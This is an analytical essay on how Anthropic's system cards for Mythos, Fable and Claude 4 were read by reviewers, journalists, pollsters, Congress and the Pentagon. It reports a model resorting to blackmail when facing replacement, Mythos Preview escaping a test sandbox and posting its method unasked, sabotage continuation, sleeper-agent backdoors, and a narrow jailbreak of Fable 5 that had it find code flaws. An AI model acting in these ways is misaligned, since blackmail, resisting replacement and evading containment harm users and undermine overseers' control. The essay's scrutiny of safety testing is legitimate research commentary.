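In his review of the November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz made the same complaint about biology as Stein-Perlman had 17 months earlier. He agreed that the model hadn't reached CB-2, but he wanted Anthropic to state "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The scores rise a little with each release, and he was not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch the model that finally made a real difference.

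Mowshowitz disagreed outright with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for models that greatly speed up AI development. Anthropic described that threshold in the Mythos Preview card as "compressing two years of progress into one". He gave this part of his review the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

His main evidence was a separate report that METR published on November 5, four days before the release. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

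The card gives an older and narrower view from METR than METR's larger study does. METR (2026) dates its observations for the card to September 23, before it had finished that study, and refers readers to the study for its broader understanding. In the card, METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, because AI could double the speed of research long before it could do all of it.

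The November 5 report doesn't settle the question either. Mowshowitz gives METR's central estimate as about 1.9 times, just short of a doubling, and AI may not account for all of that. Anthropic could reasonably conclude from those figures that it was still below the threshold. But the range includes values well above two, so Anthropic could also have crossed it already. "Gaslit" is too strong a word for a judgment this close, though Mowshowitz has good reason to want a fuller explanation.

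### The mistakes companies correct themselves

Readers learn of some errors in system cards when the company corrects them. Anthropic lists its corrections in a changelog at the front of the document. Most fix trivial errors, such as typos and broken links, but a few fix errors that would have misled a careful reader.

The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation it had wrongly attributed to the model. The quotation came from Opus 4.6 and appeared in a section of anecdotes, the kind of material forum users most like to share. Anthropic also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report.

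The Fable 5 card had a more serious error. When Anthropic published it on June 9, the executive summary rated the alignment risk "low", but the chapter on that risk rated it "very low", which is a different level on Anthropic's scale. The mistake was on one of the first pages, which people are most likely to read. Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days later.

This mistake made the model sound riskier than Anthropic believed it was. It could also have hidden the increase from "very low" to "low" that Anthropic announced in September, because someone who read only the original June summary and the new rating would have seen "low" both times.

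A reader could have caught that error by comparing two parts of the card. Anthropic corrected another error on the same day. The card described a new way of grading BenchCAD, a capability test, but Anthropic had produced the published scores before making the change. Nobody outside the company could have caught this, because outsiders see only the description and the scores and have to trust that they match.

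### Did these findings really go unnoticed?

Some coverage did connect the release of Mythos 5.2 to METR's report. TechCrunch's story mentioned that the model was Anthropic's first since the report, and the story's web address includes the words "amid RSI concerns". The connection was less prominent in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026). It quotes TechCrunch on the METR report, but its headline mentions only the launch and its first sentence is about coding, a price cut and faster responses.

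TechCrunch linked to METR's separate report, not to the card. METR is an outside group, and its report appeared the same week. The report's result, that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, fits in a few words. The disagreement over the threshold is harder to summarize because a reader needs to know what the threshold is, what METR measured and how much of the increase was due to AI.

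Developers also quickly found the passage about Fable 5's invisible limits, even though Anthropic had put it in a long paragraph. Someone quoted it in a Hacker News thread on Anthropic's card 52 minutes after the thread opened. The passage needed no interpretation because Anthropic had said plainly that users would not see the safeguards, and the developers reading it were users themselves.

Missing information, such as a threshold that a company didn't define, is much harder to pass on because there is no passage to quote. To notice the gap, a reader has to know what a good report would include, which is why STREAM needed 23 experts and 28 criteria to describe one. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote that some experts knew about the problems with the companies' tests but that "nobody else has written it up yet".

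Even under that post, one reader brought up the blackmail test, surprised that such a famous result took up only a few lines of the Claude 4 card. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic probably hadn't expected it to get so much attention, and that the company's safety case didn't depend on it. The companies said their conclusions about risk depended on the capability tests. The public was therefore discussing a result that had little to do with the release decision, and mostly left the tests that did affect it to specialists.

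Results that get worse from one model to the next fall somewhere in between. The numbers are in the card, but to notice the change, readers have to compare columns in a table or find the same test in an older document, and reporters have little time to do this. The BBC and others covered the blackmail test within about a day. Mowshowitz published his November review two days after the release, and Reed and colleagues compared their three reports months after the models came out.

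A reviewer can do the comparison for other readers and sum it up in a sentence, as Simula did with "seven times more likely". This made the finding much easier to repeat, but it left out the condition that the model was continuing sabotage someone else had written for it. Axios had similarly dropped most of the conditions from the blackmail test.

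## Does suspicion of the companies' motives change what readers see?

Few readers can rerun a company's safety tests, so many judge a system card partly by what they think the company stands to gain. This became harder in April 2026, when Anthropic described alarming hacking abilities in Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public, so at first hardly anyone other than its partners could check the description.

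### Two opposite suspicions

Some readers suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their models. A frightening model is also impressive, which helps attract customers and investors, and warnings may lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't. A reader of the AI critic Gary Marcus called the Mythos announcement "a common trick to grab headlines" and recalled rumours in 2024 that an OpenAI model was too dangerous to release. Another remembered OpenAI saying something similar about GPT-2 in 2019. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Newport approvingly cites the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's yearly iPhone launches, "except here the product is existential dread".

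The opposite suspicion is that companies play the danger down so they can keep releasing models. Simula's complaint about bad results "beneath a reassuring headline" reflects this suspicion, as does Stein-Perlman's about strong scores followed by calm conclusions. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that in September 2026 a researcher who had just quit Anthropic accused it of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". The charge is as much about where AI is heading as about any current model. But if it is true, the staff fear far more than the "low" risk ratings in the cards suggest, and their warnings are not a sales trick.

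Readers can have both suspicions about the same page. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model and also probably its riskiest. In *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, Landymore took this pairing as typical of how Anthropic likes to appear, as a leader in safety that also owns uniquely dangerous technology. He wrote that holding the model back could be responsible development or "an expertly-executed hype maneuver", and didn't choose between them.

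### What the card said

In its announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the decision was voluntary. Some readers will see this as restraint beyond what the rules demanded, and others as a marketing decision.

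Most retellings of the sandbox story, in which Mythos Preview escaped as instructed and then posted details of its method unasked, leave out a footnote. In it, Anthropic explains that the sandbox computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mythos Preview didn't show that it could reach its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems, so the incident "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment".

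Other passages further qualify the story. Anthropic had seen severe incidents of this kind only in earlier versions of the model, although the final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Outside testers found that an early version was very good at escaping sandboxes with known weaknesses or faulty settings, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current security updates.

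Landymore's article helps test whether suspicion makes people read more closely. He mentioned that the model was an earlier version and had been instructed to escape, and he quoted the footnote about the researcher eating a sandwich in a park. He left out the footnote immediately before it, about containment, which was the best evidence in the passage for his suspicion of hype. He expressed that suspicion in his opening sentence, but it had little effect on which facts he chose, and his article reads as more alarming than the card.

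Readers with the opposite suspicion could also find evidence for it. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how risky the earlier versions were when it first let its own staff use them. It also had difficulty reproducing, in its automated audits, the long sessions on networked computers in which the problems arose.

### Was the announcement overblown?

The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". He wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system. Marcus replied the day after the announcement in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, and Newport followed about a week later.

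Marcus's first reason was that the model had "a much easier job than in real life" in a test on the Firefox browser, because the sandboxing was off. This is a different kind of sandbox, a barrier inside the browser that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Newport cited a critic who made the same point and added that Mythos had built on flaws Opus 4.6 found.

They were right on both counts, as Anthropic had said in the card. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered, and a copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox or other extra defences. Nearly every successful attempt used the same two bugs, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already fixed. The test therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over a computer through an up-to-date browser.

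The test allows a comparison between models because the older ones faced the same task. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin reports two fully working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for Opus 4.6 and 181 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview still did better when Anthropic removed the two bugs exploited most often.

Marcus's second reason was that open models could already do "a fair amount" of the same work. Newport cited two findings that seemed to support this. The head of Hugging Face reported that small, cheap models "recovered much of the same analysis", and the security researcher Stanislav Fort found that all eight models he tried could spot one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

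A reader corrected this in the comments under Newport's article. The Hugging Face post was about Fort's experiment, run at the security startup AISLE, so Newport had counted one result twice. AISLE had also shown its models the faulty code directly, often with a hint about what to look for, while Mythos had to search for it. AISLE had described its results as an "upper bound" on what the small models would achieve in an unaided scan, though it argued that good software could narrow down the code for them. The reader replied that AISLE hadn't demonstrated that step, which is the hardest one. AISLE also has a product, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's evidence because of self-interest should discount AISLE's a little too.

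The last reason was that Mythos Preview was only "incrementally better" than other recent models. Newport pointed out that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. The score on one well-known cybersecurity benchmark had risen from 66.6% to 83.1%, which he considered solid progress but not a leap. He suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks.

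Several people accepted part of this argument and were still worried. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, saw no break in the trend after allowing for the model's larger size and the time that had passed, but he thought it had crossed the line where hacking ability becomes "quite scary". Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, called this a "threshold effect". IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* used Newport's own evidence, the abilities of Opus 4.6 and the models of 2025, to argue that governments should act urgently, and I find no flaw in that inference.

 

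If earlier models were already dangerous, the danger is older than the headlines suggested, and no smaller.

Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published one of the more alarming explainers, *How scary is Claude Mythos?* He later put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50". He also withdrew his line about "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He noted that iPhones are very hard to break into, and that getting inside a system requires combining enough serious flaws, not just finding them.

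### What later tests found

The first outside evidence came within a week. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when such abilities were already improving fast. Quinn, a reporter for the technology site Digit, covered the same evaluation but emphasized its limits. He wrote that it was too early to judge the "much-hyped" model because the institute couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. Both accounts are accurate, since the institute had found a clear improvement but had not tested the strongest version of Anthropic's claim.

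The fullest answer is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates the skill of finding flaws from the skill of exploiting them, which most of the April argument had treated as one.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had considered its equal, was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

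Epoch AI found two reasons for the earlier confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several benchmarks left little room for scores to improve. Newport's 83.1% came from one of these benchmarks, CyberGym, which Epoch AI suspects has essentially reached its ceiling.

Some of the index's scores come from the companies' own tests, so it is not wholly independent of them. But the biggest jumps included those on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks and on two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ExploitBench leaves the standard protections on, which partly addresses Marcus's complaint about Firefox. However, it measures how much control a model gains inside the browser's sandbox, so it doesn't show that the model could escape.

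The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if people had put as much effort into using them.

The results for curl, a widely used piece of software for transferring data, support the same conclusion. There was less room for improvement in this case because the maintainers had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it went further than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that previous models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage probably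 lay in judging which ones were serious and real.

Wiblin's figures for Firefox suggest that the model and the effort both mattered. Mozilla fixed about 25 security bugs a month in 2025, about 65 a month in February and March 2026 with Opus 4.6 and new software around it, and 423 in April, when it also had Mythos.

Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, but the public evidence clearly supports only the claim about exploits. Marcus and Newport were too dismissive of that claim and closer to right about discovery. Newport's idea that the model was a retuned Opus 4.6 has not held up. Friedman's scenario went much further than anything the tests showed.

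### How much to discount an interested source

Suspicion is a reason to give a statement less weight, and a reader can calculate how much less. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the company then announces that it does. The reader expects such an announcement 80% of the time if the model has the ability. The reader still needs to estimate how often the company would make the announcement if the model didn't have it.

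Suppose 300 of 1,000 models like this one are dangerous, and the company raises the alarm about 240 of them. If it also raises the alarm about 5% of the 700 harmless models, there are 35 false alarms, so 240 of the 275 alarms are true. A reader who sees an alarm should then raise their belief that the model is dangerous from 30% to 87%. If the company instead raises the alarm about 40% of the harmless models, there are 280 false alarms, so 240 of the 520 alarms are true and the reader's belief should rise only to 46%.

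The same reasoning applies in reverse to reassuring statements. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and the company calls 80% of its safe models safe. If it also calls 5% of its dangerous models safe, a reassurance should lower the reader's estimate to about 3%. If it calls 40% of them safe, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

| How often the company makes the statement when it is false | Belief in the danger after an alarm | Belief in the danger after a reassurance |
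|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 3% |
| 40% | 46% | 18% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |

The percentages in the first column are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any company. But the table shows that a reader who suspects hype should expect more false alarms, and one who suspects a cover-up should expect more false reassurance. Neither has reason to ignore what the company says unless the company would make the same statement whether or not it was true, as in the bottom row.

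A company's warning is worth following up even if the reader gives it little weight. Suppose an outside tester reports the same danger, and would do so 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. A reader who had thought the danger 46% likely to be real should now think it 77% likely. This assumes that the tester isn't repeating the company's mistake, for example by using the same flawed benchmark.

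Readers should also discount some claims in a card more than others, because a company gains most from the message that its model is very powerful and well under control. The Mythos Preview card says that the model failed an outsider's sandbox test, that Firefox's defences were off, and that the company had misjudged the risk to its own systems. The company gains little from these statements, so they deserve more trust than the claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities or the conclusion that catastrophic risks remain low.

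Some claims are risky to fake. Anthropic published hashes of vulnerabilities it had not yet disclosed. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, so once the document is published, anyone can check whether it matches. Wiblin took this as a sign of confidence, since Anthropic would lose credibility if it couldn't eventually reveal matching vulnerabilities. The hashes can't show how serious the vulnerabilities are, or whether a cheaper model would have found them.

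### When suspicion replaces reading

Suspicion was useful in April when it led people to check the test conditions. Critics who noticed that Firefox's sandbox was off had found a real limit on the result. AISLE ran an experiment and reported the conditions, so others could see how far the result applied.

Newport concluded that readers should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. Asking for verification is sensible, but he held the companies' critics to a lower standard, which led him to count one experiment as two. Ignoring the company would also have meant ignoring the card's own caveats, including the ones that supported his case.

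Alarmed readers made similar mistakes. Wiblin said in his explainer that the model saturated "all" existing tests of hacking ability, but Anthropic had written "nearly all". The forum post *Against Credulous AI Hype* accused him of substituting hype for analysis. It argued that better tools for finding software flaws should make people better at containing new models, since they can fix the flaws first. That is a fair point, but it depends on defenders getting the tools before attackers do.

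In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals about how they make sense of the technology. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to a familiar frame. "It's marketing" and "they're hiding something" are convenient frames because either can explain any sentence in a system card.

Marcus handled the uncertainty better in another post, *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* He guessed that the danger was "probably not as bad as they say" but credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". He passed on a friend's remark that governments need to oversee releases because nobody can separate justified panic from advertising. That overstates the difficulty, since Epoch AI made considerable progress on this within about two months, but the argument for oversight doesn't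 depend on whether the panic is justified.

### Whom does the public believe?

Polls suggest that many Americans distrust AI companies but still believe their warnings about AI. In a *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026, 26% said that AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore concluded that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". That inference is loose because people can fear AI for reasons they didn't get from the companies, and those who don't call the warnings a stunt may be unsure.

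Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of the same month, measured trust directly. It found that 24% of Americans had "a lot" or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. Yet 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. So low trust doesn't necessarily lead people to dismiss the danger, and it may make them more worried if they doubt that the people in charge will be careful.

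Surveys can fail to separate distrust of a company's honesty from distrust of its competence. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked whether people trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits". It then averaged the answers with those to two other questions, about trust in AI companies generally and whether creators can control their systems. Someone who thinks Anthropic is honest but incompetent could get the same score as someone who thinks it is competent but dishonest.

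Experiments on source labels are only indirectly relevant. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave online commenters an average trust rating of 3.69 when they were labelled as human and 2.93 when they were labelled as AI. People who trusted a commenter more also judged the commenter more favourably overall (correlation 0.89). A company's name on a safety finding might have a comparable effect, but testing that would require showing people the same finding under the company's name and under an outsider's.

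People tend to want someone other than an AI system's maker to vouch for it. The interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, had mixed feelings about self-certification and preferred an unbiased third party. One wanted something centralised so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

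## What do lawmakers and officials do with the cards?

Officials can check a system card by questioning the company in public or arranging their own tests. They can also force a model off the market, as Anthropic found in June 2026. But in the best-documented American cases, they seem to have made little use of the cards. A congressman asked about the blackmail test in words that match neither of Anthropic's accounts of it. A Pentagon official on television attributed an estimate by Anthropic's model to the company itself. The Commerce Department restricted two models three days after their release, apparently without citing their card.

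### The blackmail test reaches Congress

On June 25, 2025, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing about AI. One of the three witnesses was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark said that the company in the blackmail test was fictional and that Anthropic had produced the behaviour in "an extreme experimental situation". He didn't mention the system card, the 84% rate, or that the model could only blackmail or accept replacement. He described the victim as an executive, as in the 16-model study Anthropic had published five days earlier, rather than an engineer, as in the card.

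Clark then turned the finding into an argument about China. He wrote that it was typical of the risks of powerful AI, and that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The test results don't support that contrast, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had resorted to blackmail less often than Claude Opus 4 in the 16-model study. Clark had other reasons to worry about DeepSeek, which had published no policy on testing its models for dangerous behaviour, but he didn't mention in his statement that the American model had done worse.

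One committee member, Neal Dunn of Florida, brought up the test. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes the exchange from a video of the hearing and quotes an account by the commentator Peter Wildeford. According to Wildeford, Dunn asked about a test in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". Neither the card nor the study mentions a chief engineer, so Dunn was probably relying on someone's retelling.

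Dunn asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, because Anthropic publishes this kind of research, and added that people should do more of it and study Chinese models closely. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer."

Dunn had a point, since publishing a result doesn't reduce the danger. The card contained a better answer, because it described the unusual conditions that had produced the blackmail. Given that answer, Dunn could have asked which products give a model access to bank records, and what stops it from misusing them. Mowshowitz objected to the reassurance. He thought Clark had said many useful things at the hearing but kept retreating from the most serious ones.

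Dunn also asked about "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until something triggers hidden behaviour. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Clark replied that testing for this would probably take about a month. Clark was less confident in his written statement, where he cited Anthropic's own research on sleeper agents as a sign that some risks "can be difficult to test for". He said this showed "a need for trust in AI model developers", though a sceptical lawmaker might see the same difficulty as a reason not to trust them.

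### The follow-up questions

Clark answered further questions in writing that September. *Questions for the Record* (2025) contains seven questions from Representatives Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens, none about blackmail. Moulton asked about international rules for military AI. Stevens asked about a different part of Clark's testimony, where he reported Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek's models.

That part resembled a short system card for a competitor's product, with results on hacking, biology and AI research. In one test, the models had to speed up the training of another AI model. An updated version of R1 achieved a median speedup of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced human engineer. Anthropic also asked the models 24 questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning. The updated R1 refused to answer 4 of them, while two Claude 4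 models refused 13 and 12.

Stevens wrote that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests", but the Claude models had refused only about half, according to an addendum to the testimony. Clark repeated the correct figures in his answer but didn't point out the mistake, which flattered his company. Stevens may have been thinking of a demonstration at the hearing, in which Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed Claude declining to write a blog post promoting eating disorders and DeepSeek agreeing to do it.

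Clark did cite a system card in these answers, linking twice to the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when he described how the US government tests Anthropic's models. This was a sensible use of a card, as a source that the committee's staff could look up, but it was by a witness rather than a lawmaker.

### How 15 to 20% became Anthropic's belief

The next case began with a passage on model welfare in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. Futurism's *Laud the Claude* quotes the card's finding that the model gave itself a "15 to 20 percent probability of being conscious" under various prompts. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, raised the card in a podcast interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company didn't know whether its models were conscious.

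Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused to accept any limits beyond those set by law. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation bars military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

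Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, defended the designation on CNBC on March 12. Marcus went through Michael's remarks one by one, including the claim that "Anthropic believes that Claude has a 20% chance of being sentient right now". The table shows how the claim had changed by the time Michael made it.

| Who | When | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the card | February | Claude gives itself a 15 to 20% chance of being conscious when asked |
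| Douthat, interviewing Amodei | February | Suppose a model gave itself a 72% chance |
| Amodei, in reply | February | "We don't know if the models are conscious" |
| Polymarket, a prediction market, on X | By March 7 | Claude "may or may not have gained consciousness" and shows "symptoms of anxiety" |
| Michael, on CNBC | March 12 | Anthropic believes there is a 20% chance that Claude is sentient |

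Marcus corrected Michael's most important error, pointing out that the estimate came from Claude and that Amodei had declined to endorse it. Marcus also argued that the figure is worthless as evidence, because a language model imitates what people say about themselves and has no special insight into its own workings. Michael had also presented the top of the range as the whole estimate and left out that the model was answering researchers' questions.

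The error has some basis, because Anthropic does treat consciousness as an open question. In the same interview, Amodei said the company was "open to the idea" that a model could be conscious and had taken a precautionary approach. Michael could fairly have said that Anthropic doesn't rule out consciousness, but the company didn't put the odds at one in five by calling it possible.

Michael probably got the claim from a retelling, since he also said that Claude had been anxious, and Polymarket's post had combined consciousness with anxiety a few days earlier. Norman-Diamond (2026), in *Tech company at odds with Pentagon warns its AI possibly gained consciousness*, reported on the post for Fox News because Elon Musk had replied to it with "He's projecting." The article also quotes Amodei, who had said that researchers find activity inside the models that they associate with the concept of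 anxiety, both when a character in a text is anxious and when the model is in a situation that might make a person anxious.

Marcus wrote in his correction that Claude had only *said* it was anxious, but in the interview Amodei was describing measurements of the model's internal activity. Those measurements don't show that Claude feels anything either, but they are a different kind of evidence from a chatbot's description of its mood.

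The card's consciousness figure can't explain the Pentagon's decision, because Hegseth announced the designation about two weeks before Michael used the figure to defend it in an interview. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) gives Michael's account of how the dispute began. After the American raid on Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the operation. Anthropic called this a routine question. Palantir reported the conversation, and Michael took it as a warning that a company the military depended on might cut off access during the next fight. He took that worry to Hegseth, and it led to the designation.

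A system card could have helped with some of Michael's concerns. He worried that someone might tamper with the model, or that it might not follow instructions. Anthropic's alignment assessments cover related questions, such as whether a model deceives users or secretly undermines their work. Those results wouldn't have settled a dispute about contract terms, but they were more relevant to military reliability than the model's opinion of its own consciousness was.

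### Michael's other complaint, about the constitution

Michael also objected to Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out the values and principles it wants Claude to have. The constitution is a separate document from the system card. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* explains why Michael called it a "soul". A user discovered an early version, known as the "Soul overview", in late 2025, and Anthropic published the full text in January 2026.

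Michael began attacking the constitution before the designation. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that he described it in February as a plot to impose the company's "corporate laws" on Americans. Semafor reported that in March he was happy for Boeing to build commercial jets with Anthropic's models, but not fighter jets, because he didn't trust the output of a model with the company's policy preferences built in.

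This complaint at least concerns something Anthropic does, since it writes the constitution and trains Claude to follow it. Marcus answered that every major developer builds rules into its models and OpenAI just does it differently, so the argument would count against all of them. That is a good objection to singling out Anthropic, but it doesn't answer the underlying concern that military engineers should know what preferences a model has. Publishing the constitution makes those preferences easier to examine.

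### The export-control order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received an order from the Commerce Department. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had placed both models under export controls, which applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it. Even Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence.

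Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Axios pointed out that this left Anthropic in an odd position, because the Pentagon considered its products too dangerous for the American government to use and the Commerce Department thought the same about foreigners using them.

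Lutnick cited the Export Administration Regulations, the department's rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of the regulations, because it restricted who could use a model as well as who could obtain the technology. Lutnick didn't explain the danger, and according to Gizmodo, he didn't mention cybersecurity or a meeting with Jassy, presumably Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive.

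Most of what is publicly known about the evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it sound weak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

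Anthropic also distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which get a model to help with a specific task, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It expected someone eventually would, and said it had made this clear at launch. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies would have to stop releasing new models.

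Anthropic's strongest argument was that blocking Fable 5 does little to protect anyone if people can get the same help from GPT-5.5. That assumes the government had no other evidence. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. Officials may have known something they didn't share, or feared that a narrow jailbreak found within three days would soon lead to a broader one.

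Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic seems to have referred to the system card. Anthropic directed readers to its launch blog post for its position on safeguards. The card couldn't have resolved the dispute, because Anthropic wrote it before anyone had reported this jailbreak. But an official could have compared the new technique with the weaknesses already disclosed in the card, and asked whether the technique gave an attacker anything Anthropic hadn't expected.

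### What Congress asked

Six days after the order, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick. They asked for the department's legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria for restoring access or granting licences. They also asked whether other advanced models could face the same treatment, and requested an answer by June 26 (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

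Much of this resembles what specialist reviewers want from a system card. The lawmakers asked what standard of evidence the department had applied, and Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz had similarly asked Anthropic which test results would have crossed its thresholds. A company that publishes a card at least gives its critics something to examine. The department had restricted a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people used, but members of Congress were still asking what evaluations the department had done.

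They got part of an answer in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require a review. S&P Global (2026), which reported his testimony on July 17, described the controls as temporary. Anthropic was able to release Fable 5.1 for general use at the start of September.

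Even so, the policy remained unclear. In early August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They said the uncertainty was bad for the industry and national security.

### What officials use instead

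For many of their questions, officials have better sources than a public card, mainly direct testing. In August 2024, Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement that lets a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test its models before and after release. Clark described it to Congress as a partnership for sharing information and doing research. The government gets an early look at new models and shares its expertise on threats with Anthropic, which still decides whether to release the models.

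Government testers can also know things a company doesn't. Clark told Stevens that Anthropic had limited national security expertise compared with the government, and he wanted Congress to give federal testers more access to classified computing systems. A company can't test whether a model would help with a weapons programme it has never heard of, and classified results can't go into a public card.

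Secrecy also makes tests harder to game, because other developers can train their models to answer any questions a company publishes. Clark gave the updated DeepSeek R1 as an example. Some public tests suggested that it was approaching the best American models, but it was about six months behind on Anthropic's private tests. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so its result needs independent checking, which is a reason to have a government institute run such tests.

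Officials can also talk to the company or to people who know its products. This is faster than reading hundreds of pages, and officials can ask follow-up questions. But a private warning may go unchecked. Michael heard about Anthropic's question through Palantir, and he and Anthropic still disagree about what it meant. Anthropic believed the June order was based on one jailbreak that someone had shared with the government, and called it a misunderstanding.

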